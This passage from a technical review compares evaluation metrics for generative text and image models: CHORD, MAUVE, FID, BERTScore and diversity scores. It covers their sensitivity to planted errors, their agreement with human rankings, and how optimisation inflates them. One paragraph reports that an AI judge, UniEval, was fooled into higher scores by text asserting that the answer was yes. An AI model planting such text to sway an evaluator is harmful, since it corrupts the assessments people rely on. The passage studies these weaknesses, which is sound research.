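| Reordered sentences | 24.5 | **13.7** | 1.0 | −0.3 | **358** |
| Shuffled words | 1.1 | **72.5** | **9.7** | 0.4 | **740** |
| Repeated sentences | **56.5** | **89.7** | **60.7** | **18.9** | **857** |
| Diffusion-model sentences | **35.8** | **81.2** | **24.5** | **69.5** | **1,150** |
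| Sentences from other documents | **44.9** | **76.2** | **12.5** | **62.5** | **1,082** |
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 6.0 |

MAUVE with GPT-2 features reacts almost as strongly to paraphrases (27.3) as to contradictions (27.6), so the contradiction score alone doesn't show that MAUVE detects contradictions. MMD on MiniLM embeddings reacts to neither. A contradiction keeps the subject and most of the words of the original, so an encoder built to capture general meaning may give both texts nearly the same vector.

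Paraphrasing moved the MAUVE score by 27.8 when the editor rewrote one sentence and by 27.3 when it rewrote three. If the rewriting itself caused the shift, rewriting more sentences should have moved the score further. Shuffling words moved it by only 1.1, so GPT-2's last-token state may reflect some trait that all the machine-edited passages share, such as the way they end. A different editing procedure might give quite different numbers for this measure.

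CHORD detected all nine errors in their most severe form. With the milder versions included, it detected the error in 38 of 40 conditions. Causal reversal was the hardest error to detect, and CHORD missed it when the editor had changed only one sentence per passage.

### A judge built on the same model

Liu and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for consistency, flow and overall quality. The score was the difference between the two collections' mean ratings. This judge also detected all nine errors, with a z of 16.2 for contradictions and 9.5 for causal reversals. The z for paraphrases was 0.3.

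Much of the gap between CHORD's values and the judge's comes from the units, because MMD² is a squared distance and a difference in ratings is not. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues take it to be that the hidden states separate the collections better. If we square the judge's difference before standardising it, and assume that its noise is normal, the judge's 16.2 becomes about 78 and its 9.5 becomes about 29, compared with 84.3 and 25.6 for CHORD. For most of the other errors, CHORD's value is still larger, but by less than a factor of two.

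A judge also rates each passage separately, so an evaluator can check a rating by reading the passage. But the text being rated can distort the rating. He et al. tested UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary. When they replaced the summaries with a sentence stating that the answer was yes, the overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905.

### Whether the encoder is the bottleneck

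CHORD differs from the older measures in both its encoder and its distance. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues tested each of four encoders (prompted Qwen, GPT-2, ELECTRA and BERT) with each of four distances (Gaussian MMD, energy distance, Fréchet distance and the cluster comparison from MAUVE). GPT-2 features with Gaussian MMD detected only three of the nine errors, while prompted Qwen features detected all nine even with MAUVE's cluster comparison. Overall, changing the encoder made much more difference than changing the distance, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the representation is the bottleneck.

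The choice of distance mainly affected how many passages the test needed. Gaussian MMD separated contradictions from human text with fewer passages than the Fréchet distance or the cluster comparison, and its results varied less.

No distance can recover information the encoder has dropped, but the choice of distance can still matter. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's tests, KAD's kernel was far better than KID's at detecting contractions of the same embeddings. The text errors probably shift the mean of the Qwen embeddings, and all four distances in the grid respond to such a shift. The choice of distance could matter much more for an error that left the mean unchanged.

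Replacing GPT-2 with prompted Qwen in the grid also changes model size, training and prompt all at once. A further experiment keeps the Gaussian MMD and varies how each model is used to get one vector from a text. The table shows how many of the 40 error conditions each combination of model and method detected.

| Source of the vector | GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) | GPT-2-large (0.77 billion) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) |
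|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, coherence prompt | 11 | 8 | 38 |
| Last token, general prompt | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Last token, no prompt | 14 | 8 | 29 |
| Average over all tokens | 24 | 24 | 26 |

With averaging, the smallest GPT-2 detects almost as many conditions as a model 200 times its size. Much of GPT-2's poor performance therefore comes from relying on its last token, which is also MAUVE's default. The totals don't show which conditions each combination detected, though. Because 28 of the 40 conditions involve reordering, repetition or mixing, GPT-2 could reach 24 without detecting any contradictions.

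Relying on the last token also caused problems in larger models. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of each passage and encoded the passages with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without a prompt, the last-token measure responded 16.4 times as strongly to an error at the end as to one at the start. The coherence prompt reduced this ratio to 1.7. Averaging over tokens removed the dependence on position, but the response was close to zero at all three positions.

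In the Qwen family, all but the largest model were weak at detecting contradictions and causal reversals. The 9-billion-parameter version missed even the most severe causal reversals. Size alone is not enough, however. GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, detected only 2 of the 40 conditions with the coherence prompt, while a Qwen model half its size detected 20. In 27 conditions, GPT-2 XL reliably reacted more strongly to the paraphrase than to the error.

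The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the prompt asked about grammar instead of coherence, Qwen did about as well on reordered and mixed text but much worse on contradictions and broken transitions. Qwen did worse on every kind of error when the prompt asked about topic, sentiment or general quality.

Small encoders can also learn the task. Liu and colleagues trained encoders with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters to reproduce the large model's vectors, and both detected all nine errors in their most severe form. The training texts included contradictions and causal reversals that another model had planted, so these encoders had been trained on kinds of error that also appeared in the test.

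Liu and colleagues tested three newer general-purpose embedding models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None detected causal reversals, and they detected contradictions only with some instructions. These models are much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, so the comparison can't show whether size or the choice of features explains their weaker results.

The editor that planted the errors and the encoder that found them come from the same family of models, so CHORD might have detected the editor's habits rather than the incoherence. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a Mistral model redo the edits, and CHORD then detected 11 of 12 conditions, up from 10. It also reacted strongly to passages that contained sentences from other human-written documents, which no model had edited.

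A language model told to write a contradiction may leave traces that would not appear in an accidental one. Some edits are also doubtful examples of their error type. The published example of a causal reversal turns "You may opt out at any time" into "You may opt in at any time", which changes a fact but does not reverse a cause.

CHORD's rankings of real text generators agree closely with human judgement, but that doesn't establish which errors drive the rankings. The experimenters also planted an error in every passage. If only one passage in ten contained a contradiction, the response would be about a hundredth as large by the ε² rule, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise.

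### When a few replies are unsafe

In a small pilot on safety, Liu and colleagues started with 1,000 safe replies from a chat model and replaced between 1 and 50 per cent of them with unsafe replies. For comparison, they replaced the same number with safe replies to the same requests. The only change to CHORD was a new prompt, which asked whether the content was "harmful, unsafe, or toxic".

The table shows how much more the unsafe replacements moved each score than the safe ones did, in standard deviations of the human or safe baseline used for that measure. Granite Guardian is a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, and Liu and colleagues used its average score over the collection.

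| Share of unsafe replies | CHORD, safety prompt | CHORD, coherence prompt | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 10.23 | 9.43 | 5.15 |
| 25% | 63.27 | 36.47 | 13.94 |
| 50% | 238.38 | 135.45 | 28.28 |

CHORD reliably detected the unsafe replies when they made up at least 5 per cent of the total, and the classifier Granite Guardian did so from 10 per cent. At 5 per cent the two measures responded almost equally on average, but Granite Guardian's response varied more between resamples. MAUVE and the Fréchet distance, both with GPT-2 features, detected nothing even when half the replies were unsafe.

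When 5 per cent of the replies were unsafe, the coherence prompt worked as well as the safety prompt and a neutral prompt also reached the threshold, so detection at that level did not depend on the safety prompt. The safety prompt did better only when a quarter or more of the replies were unsafe.

CHORD's response grows almost exactly with the square of the unsafe share, as the theory predicts. Raising the share from 5 to 50 per cent multiplies the response by about 105, while the classifier's average grows by a factor of 12.5. The squared relationship also makes CHORD's response small when faults are rare. At 1 and 2 per cent the classifier has the larger response, although neither measure is reliable there.

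The pilot did not test whether the classifier's scores for single replies would have found the unsafe ones sooner than its average did.

### Negation, numbers and dropped content

When each output has its own reference, as in translation or summarisation, evaluators can compare the two directly. BERTScore is a common choice. It uses BERT to give every token in both texts a vector, then matches each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference. The average similarity of these matches is the precision. Matching from reference to output gives the recall. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, and an optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

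Missing content should lower recall, but precision can rise at the same time, so the F-score may not show the loss. He and colleagues found this when they cut the ends off summaries of 100 news articles. The openings of different summaries of an article tend to agree more than the endings, so the remaining words were easier to match. If precision rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while recall falls from 0.60 to 0.53, the F-score stays at 0.60.

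The same cuts did not fool BERTScore on single-sentence translations, where the output and the reference differed by only a few words. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision and recall separately, or giving recall more weight. Recall has a weakness of its own, since a copy of the entire article contains a match for nearly everything. Submitting the article as its own summary raised recall from 0.266 to 0.332, while precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177. (BERTScore can be rescaled, which is why negative values occur.)

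He et al. also tested negation by changing sentences such as "She went" to "She did not go", and they list no metric as failing this test. But to pass, a metric only had to give lower scores as more sentences were negated. Even a tiny drop was enough, although a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a summary.

Changed numbers pose a similar problem for BERTScore. A wrong figure in a 50-token summary directly affects one match in 50, and its vector may still be similar to that of the right figure. The vectors of nearby words also change a little because they depend on context, but the formula doesn't weight words by how much they matter to the summary's accuracy.

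An encoder can make such errors stand out if its input also includes the source. Liu and colleagues tried this with questions about short passages. They collected correct answers, then changed a number, replaced a name or flipped a negation in each one. Their prompt contained both the passage and the answer, and they compared whole collections of answers, as in CHORD.

| Encoder | Wrong number | Wrong name | Flipped negation | Correct rewording |
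|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 258.7 | 112.0 | 380.5 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2-large | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| BERT | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

BERT responds much more strongly to a wrong number than to a correct rewording, but it barely responds to a flipped negation. The large Qwen values are less impressive than they look because every answer in the altered collections was wrong. If only one answer in 20 had a wrong number, the value of 258.7 would fall to about 0.6.

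### Measures of variety

A low score from any of these measures leaves open whether the texts are poor or merely too alike. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, split the difference into two scores. They represent each collection as a set of weighted points, such as the centres of its topics in the embedding, and use the transport distance W between the two sets. They also compute N, the average distance from each model point to the nearest reference point, and κ, the average distance between two random reference points. The scores are

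fidelity = exp(−N/κ) and diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

Suppose the reference is split equally between two topics one unit apart, and a model writes only about the first. Every model point coincides with a reference point, so N is 0 and fidelity is a perfect 1. Half of the model's probability must move one unit to reach the other topic, so W is 1/2. Two random reference points are also 1/2 apart on average, so diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

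Wang and colleagues checked the scores on collections of research papers and Wikipedia articles whose topics they controlled. The diversity score rose with the number of topics covered. They also generated several sets of school mathematics problems with different amounts of variety. The diversity score rose with that variety, while the fidelity score stayed similar across the sets. Language models trained on the more diverse sets solved more problems on a separate test.

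An earlier pair of scores, borrowed from image evaluation, did not work well on text. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* found that the pair ranked unrestricted sampling as the most human-like and a more cautious setting as the best match for human variety, roughly the reverse of earlier findings. The new scores still depend on the encoder. If the encoder gives a contradictory passage nearly the same vector as a sound one, the passage will score high on fidelity.

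The Vendi Score measures the diversity of a set of texts without a reference. It uses a kernel to compute the similarity of every pair of texts and divides the resulting matrix by the number of texts. It then takes the eigenvalues of the divided matrix and returns the exponential of their entropy. A set of four sentences scores 1 if they are identical and 4 if they have no similarity to each other.

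*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared this score under two kernels, one based on shared runs of words and one on sentence embeddings, along with other diversity metrics. The task was to write four everyday sentences from a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". In one example, the embedding kernel gave a score of 1.916 for a set of near-identical paraphrases and 2.689 for a set with more varied content. Self-BLEU, which is based on shared runs of words, rated the paraphrases as more diverse.

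Zhang and colleagues then planted errors by shuffling nouns, shuffling all the words or asking for nonsense. The scores based on shared words were reliable when the sentences were well formed, but they rated these sets as highly diverse. The embedding-based scores were reliable in both cases. They place different wordings of the same idea close together, which helps when measuring diversity but can hide a contradiction.

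This study's standard of comparison was GPT-4o's rating of each set's diversity. Those ratings matched human annotators' preferences in 80.6 per cent of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues checked, all of which came from well-formed sentences. For the shuffled and nonsensical sets, the researchers told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as variety, so its ratings partly reflect that instruction.

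## How scores compare with human judgement

A measure can detect planted contradictions without ranking real systems as people would, and the reverse is also possible. Comparisons with human judgement test the ranking, usually of whole systems rather than single outputs.

### Image scores and the human eye

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is an early large comparison of automatic scores for images with human judgement. It compares the scores with a human error rate, which is higher when people have more trouble telling a model's images from real ones. The automatic scores here use DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. The table shows six of the 13 generators tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

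| Generator | Human error rate | Fréchet distance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResFlow | 0.09 | 1,301 | 0.87 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.17 | 1,089 | 0.82 |
| NVAE | 0.13 | 921 | 0.76 |
| LOGAN | 0.21 | 882 | 0.71 |
| MHGAN | 0.34 | 358 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.39 | 306 | 0.71 |

The Fréchet distance ranks these six models and three others (ACGAN, ReACGAN and BigGAN) almost as people do. The rank correlation across the nine is 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings. Only NVAE is clearly out of place. The test is fairly easy, though, because the nine models fall into a poor group and a much better one, which any reasonable measure should separate.

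Precision, the share of generated images whose vectors fall close to those of real images, fails even this test. Among the nine models, it is highest for ResFlow, whose images people least often mistook for real. Both columns use the same encoder, so a good encoder doesn't guarantee that a measure will agree with human judgement.

### Generators that outscore real photographs

These generators are old, and newer ones have exposed a different problem. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set with its training set and got an FID of 1.68. Several recent generators score lower, including BAR-L at 1.01 and RAE-XL at 1.16, so by FID their images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are.

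Sampling error probably accounts for part of the 1.68, but the generators' scores also come from 50,000 images each. A generator's images can also match the training set's means and covariances more closely than new photographs do, without looking more real. Chen's two-peaked embeddings matched them more closely than new photographs did on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues compared scores with human judgement by collecting 2,929 votes from 17 people. Each voter saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. The generator that did best against real photographs had been fine-tuned on Fréchet distances. Voters still preferred the photographs to its images, even though its FID was 0.77, less than half the photographs' own score (lower is better).

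As a remedy, they propose a ratio. For each encoder, they divide the generator's Fréchet distance from the training set by the distance of the validation photographs from the training set:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training).

Real validation photographs score 1 by definition. The final score averages the ratio over six encoders, which works because the division removes the large differences in scale between their raw distances. Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, DINOv2 and MAE were trained on images alone, and SigLIP2 and CLIP were trained on images with captions.

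| Generator | FID | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 | 3.26 |
| Drift-L (pixel) | 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.33 | 6.51 | 22.13 | 26.49 | 10.51 |
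| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 3.57 | 3.56 | 9.12 | 11.36 | 5.01 |

Real photographs rank first again on the average ratio, and the order of the generators changes. Drift-L beats PixNerd-XL on FID, but its average ratio is twice as high. The gap between the best generators and real photographs is small or absent when measured with the two convolutional encoders, but large with the other four.

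A few encoders can dominate the average. SigLIP2 and CLIP, both trained on captions, supply 77 per cent of Drift-L's total and so largely determine its rank. Yang and colleagues describe a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set, but the Fréchet distance is a squared distance, and nobody has shown that it grows in proportion to perceived difference. All six ratios compare only means and covariances.

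The human votes support the ratio only modestly. Voters preferred the fine-tuned generators to the originals, but the fine-tuning had improved both FID and the ratio, so the votes can't show which measure better matches human judgement. Yang and colleagues say that the ratio does not replace human evaluation.

### CHORD and MAUVE on the same text generators

Liu and colleagues scored six text generators and a held-out set of human text with CHORD, which compares prompted Qwen states, and with MAUVE, which compares clusters of GPT-2 states. They used ten sets of 500 texts per source. SEDD and MDLM are diffusion language models, and ELF-L and LangFlow are flow models, which are closely related. The table also shows the Qwen judge's mean rating and how often two annotators preferred a human text to the generator's in a blind comparison.

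| Source | CHORD × 100 (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Judge, 0 to 10 | Human text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.17 | 0.95 | 3.96 | |
| GPT-2-large | 19.84 | 0.77 | 2.02 | 45% |
| GPT-2-medium | 28.37 | 0.81 | 1.67 | 50% |
| ELF-L | 51.19 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 80% |
| LangFlow | 52.58 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 95% |
| SEDD | 57.05 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 80% |
| MDLM | 57.97 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 100% |

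MAUVE scores MDLM close to human text, but the annotators never preferred an MDLM passage. CHORD ranks both GPT-2 models above the diffusion and flow models, and the annotators agree. The judge also ranks the GPT-2 models higher, but it runs on the same Qwen model as CHORD, so it isn't an independent check.

The blind comparison used only ten pairs for each generator, and the annotators agreed on 49 of the 60 pairs. These results are enough to distinguish the two families but not to rank the generators within each.

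MAUVE's sensitivity to text length affects its ranking too. When texts are cut at 128, 256 or 384 tokens, the two GPT-2 models rank last of the seven sources. At 512 tokens they rise to fourth and fifth, and ELF-L falls from fourth to last. ELF-L's texts are about 930 tokens long and the other sources' are about 490, so a cut at 512 shortens ELF-L's texts but leaves most of the others nearly whole. The change in ranking may reflect that mismatch more than quality. CHORD ranks human text first, GPT-2 next and the rest last at every length from 128 to 1,024 tokens, though its ranking of the diffusion and flow models also changes with length.

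### Correlations over eight GPT-2 settings

In 2021 the MAUVE team released a larger set of human judgements, containing 3,240 comparisons. People saw two continuations of the same prompt and said which was more interesting, which made more sense and which was more human-like. The texts came from human writers and from eight GPT-2 settings: four model sizes, each with plain sampling and with nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens. People compared each pair of sources 90 times.

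Liu and colleagues turned the wins and losses into a strength score for each setting and correlated the resulting ranking with the rankings from several measures. The last column below shows how many of the 12 conditions with planted errors (contradictions, causal reversals, broken transitions or topic drift) each measure could distinguish from a harmless paraphrase.

| Measure | Human-like | Makes sense | Interesting | Errors detected (of 12) |
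|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Fréchet-BERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0 |
| MMD, MiniLM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Word entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0 |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0 |

Generative perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, here GPT-2-large. Word entropy measures how evenly a collection of texts uses different words.

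With only eight settings, small differences in these correlations mean very little. CHORD's 0.98 corresponds to one pair of neighbouring settings in the wrong order, and Fréchet-BERT's 0.95 to two such pairs. The −0.21 for MAUVE with GPT-2 features isn't good evidence of a reversed ranking, because chance is an unlikely explanation only when a correlation over eight items reaches about 0.74 in size. MAUVE's developers reported strong agreement with the same judgements when they used longer texts and larger samples. Liu and colleagues scored only the 256 tokens the annotators had seen, and MAUVE gave all eight settings similar scores.

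Nearly every other measure agrees well with human judgement, including some that cannot detect obvious faults. Word entropy, for example, ignores word order, so shuffling all the words in every text would not change its value. It still correlates at 0.81 with people's judgements of which settings sound human, because the settings differ in so many ways that a measure can rank them from vocabulary alone.

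### Different leaders among diffusion language models

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, tested newer systems. They drew 1,024 texts from each of 12 trained generators and scored the texts with several measures. Eleven of the generators were diffusion or flow models, and the other was an ordinary model that writes from left to right.

Franca and Tong also asked nine people to compare the first 35 words of two texts and choose the more fluent and coherent one, which gave 300 usable comparisons. Four language models compared the full texts. The table shows the leader on each measure, and each measure's rank correlation with the human ratings and with the ratings of Nemotron, the most decisive of the four models. Most of the correlations are calculated from the published scores and ratings.

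| Measure | What it compares | Leader | People | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | predictability to GPT-2-large | CoBit-M | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Gradient moment | average gradients of GPT-2's weights | Plaid | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| MAUVE | GPT-2-large features | left-to-right model | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Coding divergence | how well each collection compresses the other | Plaid | 0.27 | 0.23 |
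| Energy distance | hand-built features of names and discourse | LangFlow | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| MMD | runs of three to five characters | RePlaid | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Fréchet distance | GPT-2-large features | RePlaid | −0.24 | −0.59 |

Five different generators rank first on at least one measure, but ELF-M, the one people rated highest, ranks first on none. With 12 generators, only correlations above about 0.59 are clearly different from zero, so most of the correlations in the human column are compatible with no relation.

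Generative perplexity agrees best with people on ordinary systems, but it can give meaningless text a good score. Franca and Tong built a sampler that needs no training and cycles through the 400 most common tokens, producing the same meaningless list every time. The list's perplexity of 19.6 is better than that of 11 of the 12 trained systems, but its MAUVE score is 0.004, close to the worst possible.

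A measure can also correlate poorly with human judgement because judges who read one text at a time can't see repetition across texts. CoBit-M's texts resemble one another far more than human texts do. Nemotron, which judged each text separately, ranks CoBit-M third among the trained systems, perhaps because each text reads well by itself. The collection measures in the table penalise the repetition and mostly rank CoBit-M last.

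The human ratings also have limits. Real text came third, behind ELF-M and Plaid, presumably because 35-word excerpts are too short to reveal a loss of coherence. LangFlow came just behind real text, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, annotators read 120 to 190 tokens and preferred human writing to LangFlow's in 95 per cent of judgements. Both studies are small and may have used different sampling settings, but excerpt length probably explains part of the disagreement.

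The language-model judges did not agree well with each other either. Nemotron's ranking correlated at 0.67 with the human one, and both had Plaid and ELF-M in the top two places. MiniMax-M3 named no winner in 93 per cent of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts as bad, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. Unlike MiniMax-M3, the other three judges ranked every untrained sampler below every trained system.

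### Whether a stronger kernel agrees better with people

On the GPT-2 settings, the Fréchet distance on BERT embeddings matched human judgements at least as well as Gaussian MMD on MiniLM embeddings for two of the three questions. These comparisons offer little support for the idea that a Gaussian kernel, being characteristic, evaluates models better than the Fréchet distance does. However, the encoders differ, so the results don't compare the two formulas directly.

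In a cleaner comparison, Franca and Tong crossed five encoders with four distances (MAUVE, Fréchet, energy distance and Gaussian MMD). Under any one encoder, the four distances ranked the systems almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. Changing the encoder could move ELF-M from second place to ninth. Four of the systems were untrained samplers, which are easy to rank last and so raise the agreement, but the kernel's theoretical advantage still made little difference to these rankings.

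The same test suggests why the Fréchet distance did so badly in the main table. There it used all 1,280 coordinates of the GPT-2-large embeddings with only 1,024 texts, which is too few to estimate the covariances fully. Six of the 12 systems scored between 368.8 and 372.2. In the crossed test, Franca and Tong rescaled the embeddings and reduced them to 128 coordinates before computing the distance. A distance can therefore disagree with human judgement because it is poorly estimated, as well as because of what it ignores in principle.

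### Rare and subtle errors

A correlation over systems depends only on each system's typical output. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives a dangerous instruction in 1 per cent of its answers, and people always reject such an answer. In a head-to-head comparison, the faulty model wins 49.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. With 90 judgements, the number collected for each pair in the GPT-2 study, chance moves the result by about 5 percentage points. The half-point drop would reach two standard errors only with about 40,000 judgements.

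The fault therefore has almost no effect on the human ranking, so detecting it does not improve a measure's correlation with that ranking. The same is true of a fault that every system shares equally, because removing it from all of them would not change the ranking.

People may also miss subtle errors. A reader of a 35-word opening can't see a contradiction in the fifth paragraph, and a reader without the source can't tell that a figure is wrong. Fréchet-BERT had 0.95 agreement with people on which settings sounded human, but it detected none of the 12 conditions in which a passage contradicted itself, reversed a cause or lost coherence. An evaluator can test whether a measure detects such errors by planting them at the rate expected in use.

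## What happens when a generator is optimised against a fixed measure

A measure that ranks existing generators much as people do may stop doing so once developers optimise generators against it. Better systems tend to get better scores when developers use the measure only to evaluate finished systems. But when they use the score to train or choose a generator, they favour any change that lowers the measured distance, whether or not it improves the outputs.

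Developers can optimise a generator against a fixed measure by selecting among existing outputs, searching directly for outputs that score well, or training the generator on the score.

### How a score becomes a correction

During training, the software calculates how a slight change to each pixel of each generated image would affect the score, then adjusts the generator to lower the score. A pixel affects the score only through the image's embedding, and the embedding affects it only through the statistics that the measure compares.

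For the Fréchet distance, the correction has a simple form. Let the generated embeddings have mean m₁ and covariance C₁, and the reference embeddings mean m₂ and covariance C₂. Differentiating the formula shows that training pushes each generated embedding e straight towards the point

t(e) = m₂ + T(e − m₁),

where T is the matrix that stretches a cloud with covariance C₁ into one with covariance C₂. With a single coordinate, T is the ratio of the two standard deviations. The same linear rule applies to every image, and it moves the cloud as a whole to the right place and gives it the right spread.

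Suppose the reference embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, and half of the generator's embeddings are −1 and half are 1. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so t(e) = e and the gradient is zero for every image. Training stops, even though the two distributions are very different.

Optimising a generator against MMD moves the embeddings of its outputs along the slope of a function f, which is an embedding's average similarity to the reference embeddings minus its average similarity to the generated ones. If the kernel is characteristic, f is flat everywhere only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. But no kernel can correct a fault that leaves the embedding unchanged.

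Training can also make images worse. It moves an embedding by changing pixels, and it favours changes that move the embedding a long way for a small adjustment to the generator. Such a change might be a better-drawn ear or a faint pattern of noise that activates the same features. The two changes improve the score equally if they move the embedding equally.

### Selecting among existing images

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate is the mildest form of optimisation because it can't introduce faults that the generator didn't already produce. The gain in quality depends on how closely quality correlates with score. If both are roughly normal across the candidates, with correlation r, the best-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 2.5r standard deviations above it in quality.

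Selecting among a generator's images can still change FID greatly. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, took images from the generator StyleGAN2 and changed only how often each one appeared in the sample.

1. Generate 250,000 images and compute their Inception embeddings.
2. Give every image a weight, equal at first.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the FID between the weighted images and the real ones as low as possible.
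4. Draw 50,000 images at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

The experiment on a smaller collection of dog photographs started from 25,000 generated images. The table shows the effect on FID and on Fréchet distances computed with three other encoders, which were not used to choose the weights.

| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
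|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

A 60 per cent improvement from a new generator would count as a major breakthrough, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear difference in the images. Realistic images and images with obvious artefacts were each about as common among those with the largest weights as among those with the smallest. The researchers inspected the images themselves rather than holding a blind vote, but the small changes under SwAV and CLIP support their finding.

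This happened because Inception was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and its embedding is one linear step away from the category scores. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, which would explain why its distance also fell a long way. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception assigns portraits to categories such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the parts of a portrait that affected FID most were mostly outside the face.

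A cruder selection, which only matched how often each category was the top prediction, lowered FID on faces by 11 per cent and the CLIP distance by less than 1 per cent. A generator that shows too few seat belts differs from its reference, so FID should fall when that share is corrected, but the lower score doesn't show that the faces are better.

Using a different kernel on the same embeddings did not help. The reweighting targeted FID, but on faces it also lowered KID by 87.5 per cent and an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic, by 88.1 per cent. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got similar results with seven bandwidths. In their published figures, the Gaussian score is between 0.41 and 0.51 times KID on all five datasets, both before and after the reweighting. One would expect such a steady ratio if both scores mostly measured the gap between the mean embeddings, which the reweighting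 had largely closed.

Similar distortions can arise when nobody is deliberately optimising FID. Projected FastGAN is a generator whose training relies on a second network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell real images from generated ones. It reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, but its faces were visibly more distorted and its Fréchet distance on CLIP embeddings was much worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network passed information about ImageNet features to the generator.

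They still consider FID useful for comparing settings of the same model, where they think a lower score generally means better images. This view draws partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models. FID becomes unreliable when the architectures or training methods differ substantially. The score also depends on the evaluation software. The same StyleGAN2 face model had an FID of 5.30 with one version of the Inception network and 3.69 with another.

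### Searching for images with the right statistics

Images can be optimised against FID directly, without a generator. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to match the mean and covariance of the Inception features of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images were unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 other real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave 31.1 for the optimised noise and 76.0 for real images.

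The photographs score poorly largely because the samples are small. A set of 512 embeddings varies in at most 511 directions, while the embedding has 2,048 coordinates, so two sets of real photographs have very different sample covariances. This difference shrinks as the samples grow. The small sample size hurts the noise images' score much less because Chen fitted them to the photographs later used as the reference.

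The experiment shows that unrecognisable images can come close to a given mean and covariance, but not that they would score better than real photographs in a standard evaluation with 50,000 images, where 24.7 would be a poor score. A fair comparison would score both sets against fresh photographs.

The search could adjust about 6.3 million values across the 512 images, three times the number of averages that FID compares. KID did not detect the noise either, although it also uses third moments and Chen had not optimised the images against it. Its estimate was −0.00005 for the noise and 0.00001 for the held-out photographs, both practically zero. For comparison, a diffusion model in Chen's CIFAR-10 tests had a KID of 0.0148.

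ZID, the test that Chen designed, gave the noise a score of 17.2 and the photographs 0.86. ZID uses the same Inception embeddings as FID and KID, so the embeddings must contain information that distinguishes the noise from photographs, which FID and KID did not pick up. In the reweighting experiment, however, the problem seems to have been the encoder, because the distance computed with a Gaussian kernel on Inception embeddings fell as much as KID did, while the CLIP distance barely changed. ZID's success here doesn't show that it would still work if a search were optimised against ZID itself.

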